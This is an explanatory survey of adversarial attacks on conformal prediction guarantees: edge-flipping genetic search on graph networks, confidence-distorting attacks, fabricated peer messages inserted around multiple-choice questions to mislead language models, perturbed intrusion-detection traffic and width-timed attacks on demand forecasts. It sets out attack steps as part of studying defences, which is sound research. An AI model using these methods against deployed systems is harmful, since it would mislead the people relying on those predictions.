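In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues ask whether worst-case guarantees are worth the computation they require, focusing on single predictions instead of conformal sets. A standard smoothing certificate proves, with high confidence, that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction for one image. In the paper's ImageNet tests, this took 2,000 runs of a ResNet-50 per image. The researchers argue that a guarantee on the average error rate is sometimes enough, since most inputs a system receives are probably clean.

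Their faster method replaces the certificate with a test on one noisy copy of the input. They calibrate the test so that, on average, the attacker changes the prediction and the test still approves it on at most 5% of inputs. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, and the test adds one, for a total of 51. The table shows the share of images that each method approves at σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget | Full certificate, 2,000 runs | Quick test, 51 runs | False approvals by the quick test |
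|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

At the smallest budget, the quick test approves four fifths as many images as the full certificate and uses about a fortieth of the computation. At a budget of 0.50, it approves only about half as many. A defender can also run the full certificate on the images that the quick test rejects. At a budget of 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs. That is a higher share than the full certificate approves alone, because the quick test may approve some images that the certificate would reject.

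The weaker guarantee assumes the attacker doesn't control which clean images arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% for rare classes or particular kinds of input. Coverage floors for conformal sets are also averages over inputs, so an attacker who could recognise the poorly covered images would send only those.

Gendler and colleagues found that coverage could differ between classes when they attacked their CIFAR-10 predictors. With smoothed APS scores and an ordinary threshold, coverage was close to the target in every class. With HPS, it varied widely, and four of the ten classes tended to have too little coverage. The overall HPS coverage of 86.78% therefore overstates the protection for images from those classes.

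## Attacks that rewire graphs

The inputs in a graph are connected, so an attack on one can affect others, whereas perturbing one photograph leaves the scores of all other photographs unchanged. CoraML, a common benchmark, is a citation network of 2,810 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, each of the 7,981 citations is an edge, and the task is to assign every paper to one of seven subfields. A graph neural network (GNN) starts from the words in each paper's title and abstract, and each of its layers combines a paper's data with that of its neighbours. An attacker who adds or deletes citations can therefore change the prediction for a paper without editing its text.

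### How one edge moves many scores

Unlike a pixel, an edge can't change slightly, only be added or removed, so the perturbation budget is a number of flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues set it as a share of the edges that touch the targeted nodes. In their CoraML experiments, roughly 1,500 edges touch the 281 test papers being targeted, so a budget of 1% allows about 15 flips.

With a two-layer GNN, a new edge can change the predictions for the two papers it joins and all their neighbours, typically about a dozen papers in total. Some of these papers may be in the calibration set. If the defender computes the threshold on the current graph, the attacker can change the threshold as well as the test scores.

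In the inductive setting, nodes and edges arrive after training, and each arrival can change the scores of older nodes. Bojchevski (2026) explains in *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* that scores from before and after an arrival are not exchangeable, even if the nodes themselves are. Recomputing the threshold each time the graph changes restores the coverage guarantee for exchangeable nodes.

But it also gives the attacker a new option. In the running example with 19 calibration scores, the threshold is the 18th smallest, 0.58. Suppose the 17th is 0.54, and a new edge makes the 18th node easier to classify, which lowers its score from 0.58 to 0.30. The threshold falls to 0.54. Any test node whose true label scored between 0.54 and 0.58 loses that label from its prediction set, even if the edge did not affect that test node.

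On images, attacking the calibration set in the same way as the test set brought coverage back to 90%. Recomputing the threshold on an attacked graph does not restore coverage, because the attacker can concentrate the edge flips around the targets and so treat them differently from the calibration nodes. If the defender could instead draw calibration nodes at random from the targets after the attack, the scores would be exchangeable again and coverage would hold, probably with larger sets. However, the defender would need the true labels of the nodes drawn.

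### How EvA searches for edges

EvA, the attack that Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose, is a genetic algorithm. On CoraML, it works as follows:

1. Number all 3.9 million possible pairs of papers. A candidate attack is a list of pairs to flip, where a flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. Start with 1,024 random lists in which every pair includes at least one target.
2. Apply each list to the clean graph, run the GNN and compute the candidate's fitness, such as the model's accuracy on the targets.
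3. Choose parents in small tournaments: draw two candidates at random and keep the more damaging one.
4. Combine two parents by cutting their lists at 30 random positions and joining pieces from both (crossover).
5. Replace each entry in the new lists with a random pair with a probability of 1% (mutation). At least one end of the new pair must be a target that the model still classifies correctly.
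6. Keep the best candidates alongside the new ones and return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

No list is longer than the budget, so the search needs no projection step. Only about one in 500 pairs of papers is linked by a citation, so a random flip nearly always adds one.

The restriction in step 5 saves budget because a flip far from every target cannot change the targets' predictions. A coverage attack could similarly skip targets whose true label is already outside the prediction set. That rule would be less reliable, since the label can re-enter the set if later flips raise the threshold.

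Gradient-based attacks have trouble with edges for two reasons. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but a flip goes from 0 to 1. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found flips that raised the loss when the gradient predicted a fall. The gradient also measures the effect of each edge separately, but two flips that each lower the loss can raise it together.

A conformal objective includes a quantile and a count, both of which change in jumps. An attacker could smooth the count, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* does with its soft set size, but would also need to smooth the quantile. EvA needs neither approximation because it computes the real objective for each candidate and compares the results.

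In one experiment, the choice of objective had a large effect on accuracy. At a budget of 5%, a basic genetic algorithm that maximised cross-entropy left a GCN, a standard type of GNN, with 78.9% accuracy on CoraML. Restricting mutations to the targets lowered this to 72.5%. Changing only the fitness, from cross-entropy to accuracy, lowered it to 54.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 53.0%.

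When EvA attacks a single node, it uses a smooth margin loss instead of accuracy, which can only be 0 or 1 for one node. When each attack could flip up to ten edges, EvA failed on two CoraML nodes, while PRBCD, a leading gradient-based attack, failed on 16. PRBCD did better when only one flip was allowed, because it misses interactions between edges and a single flip involves none.

### Lowering coverage or enlarging the sets

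For a list of flips P, let s_P(v, k) be the nonconformity score of label k for node v on the altered graph, and let q_P be the threshold. EvA's two conformal objectives are

coverage attack: minimise the average over targets v of 1{ s_P(v, y_v) ≤ q_P }

size attack: maximise the average over targets v of Σ_k 1{ s_P(v, k) ≤ q_P }

The first is the coverage on the targets, and the second is their average set size.

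The defender draws the calibration set at random from the "unlabelled" nodes, whose labels the model did not see in training, and the attacker doesn't know which nodes were drawn. EvA therefore computes q_P from all the unlabelled nodes, about 1,700 on CoraML. Because the calibration set is a random sample, its quantile should be close to the quantile of the whole group. With 100 calibration nodes, the sampling error in coverage is again about three percentage points.

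The attack is still harder when the attacker doesn't know which nodes are used for calibration. With 100 calibration nodes and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. An attacker who knew the calibration nodes could pick ten with low scores and raise those scores above all the others. This would lift the threshold above every original score and enlarge the prediction set of every target node. An attacker who didn't know them would have to raise the scores of about a tenth of the whole group, or 170 nodes.

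The paper implies, but never states, that the defender recomputes the threshold on the attacked graph. The search includes a quantile computation, and its stated aim is to widen the gap between calibration and test scores. If the threshold were fixed on the clean graph, the attacker could compute it once and then ignore the calibration nodes. The paper does mention recalibration on the clean graph, but as the condition under which coverage holds before an attack. Its coverage results are therefore best read as losses that remain after recalibration on the attacked graph.

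### Results on CoraML

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the two conformal attacks on an ordinary GCN and an adversarially trained one, in the inductive setting. They chose this setting because a model that sees the whole clean graph during training can appear robust by memorising it. They trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged results over five random splits.

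Coverage fell quickly as the budget grew, but more slowly with adversarial training. The size attack enlarged the sets of both models. The paper reports the conformal results only as curves, without numbers for individual budgets, and gives neither the target coverage nor the nonconformity score. The curves show that edge flips can break the guarantee, but they can't be compared in detail with the image results.

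The paper gives figures for EvA's attacks on accuracy, which indicate how strong the search is. The ordinary GCN had a clean accuracy of 81.1%. The numbers of flips are estimates based on the graph's size. The last column is for a GCN trained on graphs that PRBCD had attacked.

| Budget | Flips, roughly | Ordinary GCN, PRBCD | Ordinary GCN, EvA | Adversarially trained GCN, EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
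| 1% | 15 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| 2% | 30 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 150 | 58.5% | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 300 | 47.2% | 35.4% | 41.9% |

At a budget of 10%, EvA lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 39 points and PRBCD lowered it by 23. Adversarial training recovered only seven of the points lost to EvA. As with images, the loss of coverage can't be read directly from these accuracy figures, and here the threshold also changes when the graph does.

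The attack's effect also depends on the type of GNN. At a budget of 15%, EvA reduced accuracy to 37.7% for the GCN and 9.4% for a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The conformal curves cover only the GCN, so they may understate the effect on other models.

At a budget of about 5%, many of the attacked models were less accurate than a plain neural network that uses each paper's words and ignores citations. Rewiring would not affect a conformal predictor built on such a network, because its scores don't depend on the edges. But the predictor would probably need larger sets on a clean graph, because it uses less information.

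### Changing words instead of citations

An attacker might also alter the papers' text. CoraML records whether each of 1,433 words appears in a paper's title and abstract, so the attacker again flips bits. Zargarbashi and colleagues' separate limits on additions and deletions matter here because most words are absent from most papers.

Their main experiments measure coverage under attack only on CIFAR-10 images. For CoraML, they report the size of prediction sets that are guaranteed to withstand a given number of word flips. This shows how much the protection enlarges the sets, not how much damage an attack does. They calibrated a GCN on 100 to 150 nodes and tested it on 2,480. The sets grew with the number of flips, but they again report the results only as curves.

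The calculation behind such guarantees shows how much damage a few deleted words might do. As in the smoothing defences for images, the predictor averages its scores over noisy copies, but here the noise adds and removes words. Suppose the noise has a 60% chance of removing each word in the text and a 1% chance of adding each absent word, the rates Akhondzadeh and colleagues used in one of their tests of guarantees. A word in the clean text is then missing from 60% of the noisy copies, which rises to 99% after the attacker deletes it.

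In the worst case, the true label's nonconformity score is positive only on the copies without that word. An average score of 0.30 can then rise to

0.30 × 0.99 / 0.60 = 0.495

With two deleted words, the limit is 0.30 × (0.99 / 0.60)² ≈ 0.82, and with three it is about 0.98. If the threshold for the averaged scores is 0.58, the true label is certain to stay in the prediction set after one deletion but not after two.

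These limits assume the worst possible score function, and a real GNN may be much less sensitive. Zargarbashi and colleagues get tighter limits by using the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies, not only the average. This made the prediction sets smaller, especially on ImageNet and CoraML.

### Distorting a GNN's confidence

A more recent attack changes edges to distort a network's confidence while keeping its predicted label. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, give the example of a fraudster who connects to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the fraudster's account fraudulent, but its confidence might drop from 99% to 60%, too low for automatic action.

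They first tried to adapt the calibration attacks that Obadinma and colleagues had used on images. Raising confidence worked well, and many predictions ended close to 100%. Lowering it often failed because flipping a single edge can change the predicted label, which the attack does not allow. Many attempts ended without a single allowed edge flip, mainly on nodes with about 55% confidence.

Their improved attack, UGCA, estimates in advance whether a flip will change the label. If p_m and p_n are the probabilities of the top two labels, the label should survive when

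(p_m − p_n) + (estimated change in p_m − p_n) > 0

For example, if the gap is 0.10 and the estimated change is −0.15, the attacker would skip that edge. The estimate comes from a gradient, so it can be wrong for the reasons that motivated EvA. To compensate, UGCA switches to a loss that restores the original label if a flip changes it, and explores several sequences of flips in parallel.

UGCA pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all labels, whereas the image attack closes the gap between the top two. UGCA substantially increased expected calibration error without reducing accuracy. Dang and colleagues argue from theory that more accurate models, and models with more classes, are more vulnerable to such attacks.

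They measured calibration error, not conformal sets. As with the entropy attack on images, a nearly uniform output would empty an HPS set with a cut-off of 0.42 and enlarge an APS set with a threshold of 0.90 to about 6.3 of the seven labels. Real attacks would probably have a smaller effect, because the attacker can only change edges in ways that keep the predicted label.

### What the attacker needs

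EvA's conformal attacks use true labels, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues call EvA a black-box attack because it needs only the model's outputs. The coverage attack uses the targets' labels, and both conformal attacks use the labels of the 1,700 nodes that stand in for the calibration set. These nodes are "unlabelled" only in the sense that the model did not train on their labels. An attacker without the labels would have to guess them, perhaps from the model's predictions on the clean graph, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't test how much guessing would weaken the attack.

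EvA also has to score many altered graphs, about 512,000 with 1,024 candidates per round and 500 rounds. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this on a single GPU, because the program can process all of a round's candidates together. An attacker who had to change a live network and wait for new predictions could not make that many queries. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic.

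Letting the attacker connect any two nodes is another strong assumption. In a test on accuracy, the attack could not increase any node's number of edges by more than half. At a budget of 10%, the GCN's accuracy was 56.1% with this limit and 42.0% without it, so some of EvA's strength comes from changes that a defender might notice. In another test, on the much larger citation network Ogbn-Arxiv, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes and targeted 1,500 others. At a budget of 1%, EvA reduced accuracy to 59.3% and PRBCD to 64.9%. At 5%, the results were almost equal, at 53.9% and 54.7%.

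The conformal experiments included neither restriction and used only CoraML, a small graph by current standards. Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented EvA at ICLR 2026 and describe it as the first attack on graph structure to break conformal prediction for inductive GNNs. Three of the four researchers behind EvA also wrote the study of word flips, so most of this evidence comes from one group.

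## Attacks on sets for text, network traffic and time series

For text and network traffic, an attacker's limits depend on which parts of the input they can reach, so pixel norms make little sense. For example, an attacker may control the text around a question but not the question itself, or the traffic sent to a server but not the server's replies.

### Fabricated peers around an unchanged question

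A language model that answers multiple-choice questions gives each option a probability, so split conformal prediction applies to it directly. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this use in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* and examined how well exchangeability holds when test questions come from subjects outside the calibration set. Hu and Su changed the text that accompanied the questions while keeping the questions the same.

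Their main experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from the benchmarks ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The HPS threshold came from answers that the models gave alone. The fabricated conversation consisted of six one-line messages from invented participants, each naming an option without giving a reason. An attacker needs only a way to insert messages into the conversation, not gradients. The table gives averages over three runs, with one threshold for all four models.

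| Fabricated messages | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All six name the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All six name the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Only unanimous wrong answers lowered coverage. Giving one of the six participants a title such as "committee chair" made almost no difference. With a 99% target, coverage did not fall, but the sets contained nearly every option. In a wider test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage at the 90% target fell to 69.8%.

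The loss at the 95% target comes largely from the shared threshold. When each model had its own threshold, coverage under attack was about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral, the two models that had lost the most coverage. At the 90% target, coverage was still well below the target for three of the four models, even with separate thresholds.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured the behaviour behind these losses in the same four models. When the six participants disagreed, with three backing the correct answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their own correct answers. When all six backed one wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct answers helped less, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain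 part of this difference. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The messages affected some models much more than others. In the next table, each model has its own threshold and a 90% coverage target. The last column gives results for the tenth of questions just above the probability cut-off, where clean coverage was about 87% for every model.

| Model | Correct answer's mean probability, alone | Mean change under attack | Coverage under attack, all questions | Coverage under attack, just above the cut-off |
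|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.753 | −0.151 | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.612 | −0.226 | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.583 | −0.384 | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.765 | −0.747 | 60.1% | 36.3% |

Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, so confidence on clean questions doesn't show which model is vulnerable. Model size doesn't either, since coverage fell to 63.0% for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, even though it gave correct answers the highest mean probability before the attack (0.883). The number of times fabricated messages changed a model's answer was a better predictor. Across six models, the rank correlation between this count and coverage under attack was −0.89 on the two main benchmarks and −0.71 on the wider set of tasks. Six models are too few to establish a safe level for this count, and all are small or old by current standards.

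APS sets appeared robust to the attack, with coverage on the low-confidence questions changing by between −3 and +6 points. Hu and Su explain that the APS threshold was 0.9997, so the sets contained an average of 4.0 of the four options and the attack could remove almost none. The threshold was probably so high because the models were confidently wrong on about a tenth of the questions even without an attack, which puts the true label's APS score close to 1 for those questions.

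### A stable average and a failing subgroup

Hu and Su built a predictor by averaging the four models. Under attack, its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage fell much further, from 87.3% to 47.4%, on the low-confidence questions just above the cut-off, where a user has particular reason to want a set instead of a single answer.

The size of this subgroup loss is uncertain. The experiment had 300 questions, and each split used half of them for testing, including about 15 from the subgroup. The subgroup's coverage under attack had a standard deviation of 21 points across splits. Averaging over 2,000 splits removes most of that variation, but not the uncertainty from using the same 300 questions in every split.

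An attacker can do this kind of damage without lowering the average much. One of the attackers described earlier picked the 10% of questions on which the predictor reported the least confidence, and coverage on them fell by about 40 points. Since they made up only a tenth of all questions, the effect on overall coverage was

0.10 × 40 points = 4 points

and it fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. Even if the attack had removed every true label from the chosen questions, overall coverage would still have been about 81%.

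As with attacks on a few images, an operator who monitors only average coverage could attribute this drop to chance, since clean coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A larger labelled sample would show that the drop was real, but not that nearly all of it came from a small group of questions. Gemma is a more extreme case, because its overall coverage didn't fall at all when every question was attacked, while coverage just above the cut-off dropped by 16 points. Coverage on other questions must have risen to offset this.

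To find such a loss of coverage, the operator must measure coverage separately for questions of different difficulty. Grouping questions by the confidence the model reports under attack could fail, because the attack may have made the model confident in the wrong answer. To group them, the operator would need to ask each question again without the surrounding messages, and measuring coverage would also require the correct answers. A system that acts without human review when the set contains a single label may also act on the attacker's answer if the attack leaves only that answer in the set.

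### Whether the context is part of the input

Hu and Su define the input as the question alone. They argue that the coverage guarantee applies to questions, that the defender calibrates on questions, and that the messages come from outside. Under this definition, the attack leaves the input unchanged and alters only how the model scores it. They call this a "score-mechanism shift".

The definition of the input matters for weighted conformal prediction, a standard repair that weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are at test time relative to the calibration data. If the input is the question alone, its distribution is the same in both, so every weight is one and the repair has no effect.

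The alternative is to treat everything the model reads as its input. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They convert whole prompts into numerical summaries of their meaning, train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones, and use its output to set the weights. They designed the method for ordinary changes of subject, and it requires a batch of prompts from the new setting.

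Hu and Su accept that fabricated messages would count as an ordinary change of input under this wider definition, but argue that weighting still wouldn't help, because the attacker can change the messages after the defender has estimated the weights. Weighting also fails if the calibration prompts contain no messages from other participants, because no choice of weights can make them resemble prompts that do.

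The wider definition fits the mechanics better because the model's parameters stay fixed and it receives different text, just as an image classifier receives different pixels. The narrower definition describes what a user may think the guarantee covers. Under both definitions, the measured loss is the same and occurs because the test scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

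A defender can avoid part of the problem by calibrating with the context included. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have three language models debate each question over four rounds. They run the same debate on the calibration questions and compute a separate threshold for each round. With a 95% target, coverage stayed between 93.0% and 97.6% in every round on all ten datasets, even though the models often misled each other. On the eight subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions they had first disagreed about.

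The guarantee requires the debate to run the same way at test time as during calibration, and an attacker who inserts messages breaks that condition. However, Hu and Su attacked predictors calibrated on answers given without debate, so their results don't show how much coverage a predictor calibrated on real debates would lose. The loss might be smaller, because that predictor's threshold would already allow for some wrong agreement.

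Hu and Su also calibrated on answers given under the attack. Overall coverage returned to 90.0%, and coverage on the low-confidence subgroup recovered to 83.9%. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, as sets usually do with attacked calibration. The defender would also have to know in advance which questions the attacker will target.

Surrounding text can also undermine a conformal guarantee about longer answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a method that splits a model's answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. The method is meant to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that all the remaining claims are true. They found that this guarantee did not hold when there were distractors that were absent from the calibration data. An answer with every claim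 deleted counts as true, so the method can satisfy the guarantee without giving any information, just as a prediction set can by including every possible label.

### Traffic features the attacker can change

An intrusion detector classifies network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two machines. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, sorts the features of a flow by who controls them:

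- The attacker directly controls features of the traffic they send, such as packet counts, byte counts and totals of certain flags.
- They can influence some statistics that cover many flows by repeating a behaviour.
- They can't control features that depend on the remote machine or the network.

The main tests used LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned separately for each of three benchmarks. The model took each network flow's features as text and assigned a probability to each of five labels, such as denial-of-service attack. Li used the HPS score with a 95% coverage target, and in each of three runs drew 300 flows for calibration and 300 for testing.

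The first perturbation added uniform random noise to the features the attacker directly controls. Li used noise of up to 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale. A further step made each flow consistent again, for example by recomputing a rate after its packet count had changed. This step can move the recomputed features by more than the nominal budget, and it doesn't guarantee that real packets could produce the flow.

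The table shows coverage on the perturbed flows with three kinds of calibration. "Reweighted" means weighted conformal prediction on clean flows, and "matching noise" means that the calibration flows received random noise of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Budget | Clean | Reweighted | Matching noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.30 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
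| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.30 | 36.1% | 35.3% | 96.8% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.15 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.30 | 8.0% | 50.9% | 94.2% |

On RT-IoT2022, random noise alone removed the true label from most sets, so a large loss of coverage doesn't require a skilled attacker. Reweighting didn't reach the target coverage on any benchmark. Its coverage was also unstable, at 16%, 73% and 64% in the three RT-IoT2022 runs at the larger budget. Li attributes this to how little the clean and perturbed flows overlap, which leaves a few calibration flows with nearly all the weight.

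### Two repairs and what they cost

Li first proposes calibrating on matching noise. This restored coverage, but the sets were more useful on one benchmark than the other. On HIKARI-2021, the true label was always among the model's top two, and most sets contained only one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, the sets averaged 4.2 of the five labels at the smaller budget and 4.5 at the larger one. The noise had damaged the model's ranking of the labels. The top four included the true one only 92.2% of the time, so reaching 95% coverage often meant returning all five.

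Rare kinds of attack still had poor coverage. With one threshold for all classes, the lowest coverage for any class was 48% on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018. Using a separate threshold for each class raised these minimums to 98% and 94%. This made the sets larger on HIKARI-2021, but on CIC-IDS-2018 they were already so large that they barely grew.

An attacker who selects among random perturbations can break the repaired guarantee. Li drew 20 random perturbations for each test flow and kept the one that most reduced the detector's probability for the true label. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage fell from the 95% target to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. When Li used a substitute model to choose the perturbation, coverage stayed close to the target, although the chosen perturbations still changed 66% to 72% of the detector's correct predictions.

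The detector's scores therefore helped the attacker a great deal. The search was still weak because it only picked the best of 20 random tries, and a better method would probably do more damage. The defender could apply the same search to the calibration flows, as Carlevaro and colleagues do with a list of attacks on images, but sets that already contain more than four of the five labels cannot grow much.

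The other repair removes the features that the attacker can reach. Li randomly perturbed the directly controllable ones, watched which other features changed as a result, and dropped both groups. On RT-IoT2022, the only benchmark in this test, five features remained:

- the duration of the flow
- the number of packets sent back
- the total payload sent back
- a count of one type of flag in the returned packets
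- the initial window size of the returned connection

If the attacker can't change anything the model reads, they can't change its scores or the prediction set, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the attacker's strength. The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B under the 20-try attack. "Partly restricted" means the model no longer uses the directly controllable features but still uses those computed from them.

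| Features | Clean accuracy | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4% | at most 0.6% |
| Partly restricted | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Only those out of the attacker's reach | 85.7% | same as clean |

Across three language models, the full restriction reduced clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points. For LLaMA3-8B, most of that loss came from the last step. Under partial restriction, the attack reduced coverage by only about half a point on average, and accuracy was 8.5 points higher than under full restriction. A defender might reasonably prefer partial restriction, although a stronger search could find more damaging changes to the remaining features.

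The text given to the fully restricted models did not change in any of the 180 rounds of the attack. This confirms that the procedure removed the right features for this simulated attacker, but a real attacker may be able to change more. For example, a sender can lengthen a flow by delaying packets, and what a server sends back depends on what it receives. The guarantee is exact only if the list of features the attacker cannot change is correct.

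### Using interval width to time an attack

Conformal output can also help an attacker decide when to attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a neural network that forecasts electricity demand one minute ahead. The attacker knows the model and sees the data as they arrive, but perturbs only a small share of the time steps.

The attack uses conformalized quantile regression, whose intervals vary in width. It works as follows:

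1. Compute the prediction interval for the current step.
2. Compare its width with the widths at recent steps.
3. If it is among the widest, for instance the top 10%, perturb the input with a gradient attack such as the fast gradient sign method.
4. Otherwise leave the input unchanged.

On the usual reading, a wide interval means that the model is uncertain, so this rule picks the least predictable moments, many of them during peak demand. The paper instead describes wider intervals as a sign of higher confidence and says that the rule picks the moments when the model is most confident.

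The researchers tested the attack on data from one household and from 25 houses in the Pecan Street database. They compared it with an existing attack that doesn't use interval width. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the forecasts under the fast gradient sign method, on data scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Budget | Household, timed by width | Household, not timed | Pecan Street, timed by width | Pecan Street, not timed |
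|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Across the gradient methods tested, the error with timing was up to 2.17 times as large on the household data and 2.42 times as large on Pecan Street, with fewer than 10% of steps attacked.

These ratios probably overstate the benefit of timing. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measured the error only at the attacked steps and didn't report the error at those steps without an attack. Wide intervals mark moments that are hard to forecast, so the errors there would have been larger anyway. Tripling the budget doubled the household error of the untimed attack but raised that of the timed attack by only 17%, which suggests that much of the timed attack's error would have occurred without it. The smaller increase may also have occurred because the timed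 attack was already closer to the largest error that such perturbations can cause.

Coverage wasn't measured either, so it is unknown how often the true demand fell outside the interval. An attacker who wanted the interval to miss the true demand would usually do better to wait for narrow intervals, because a smaller shift is then enough.
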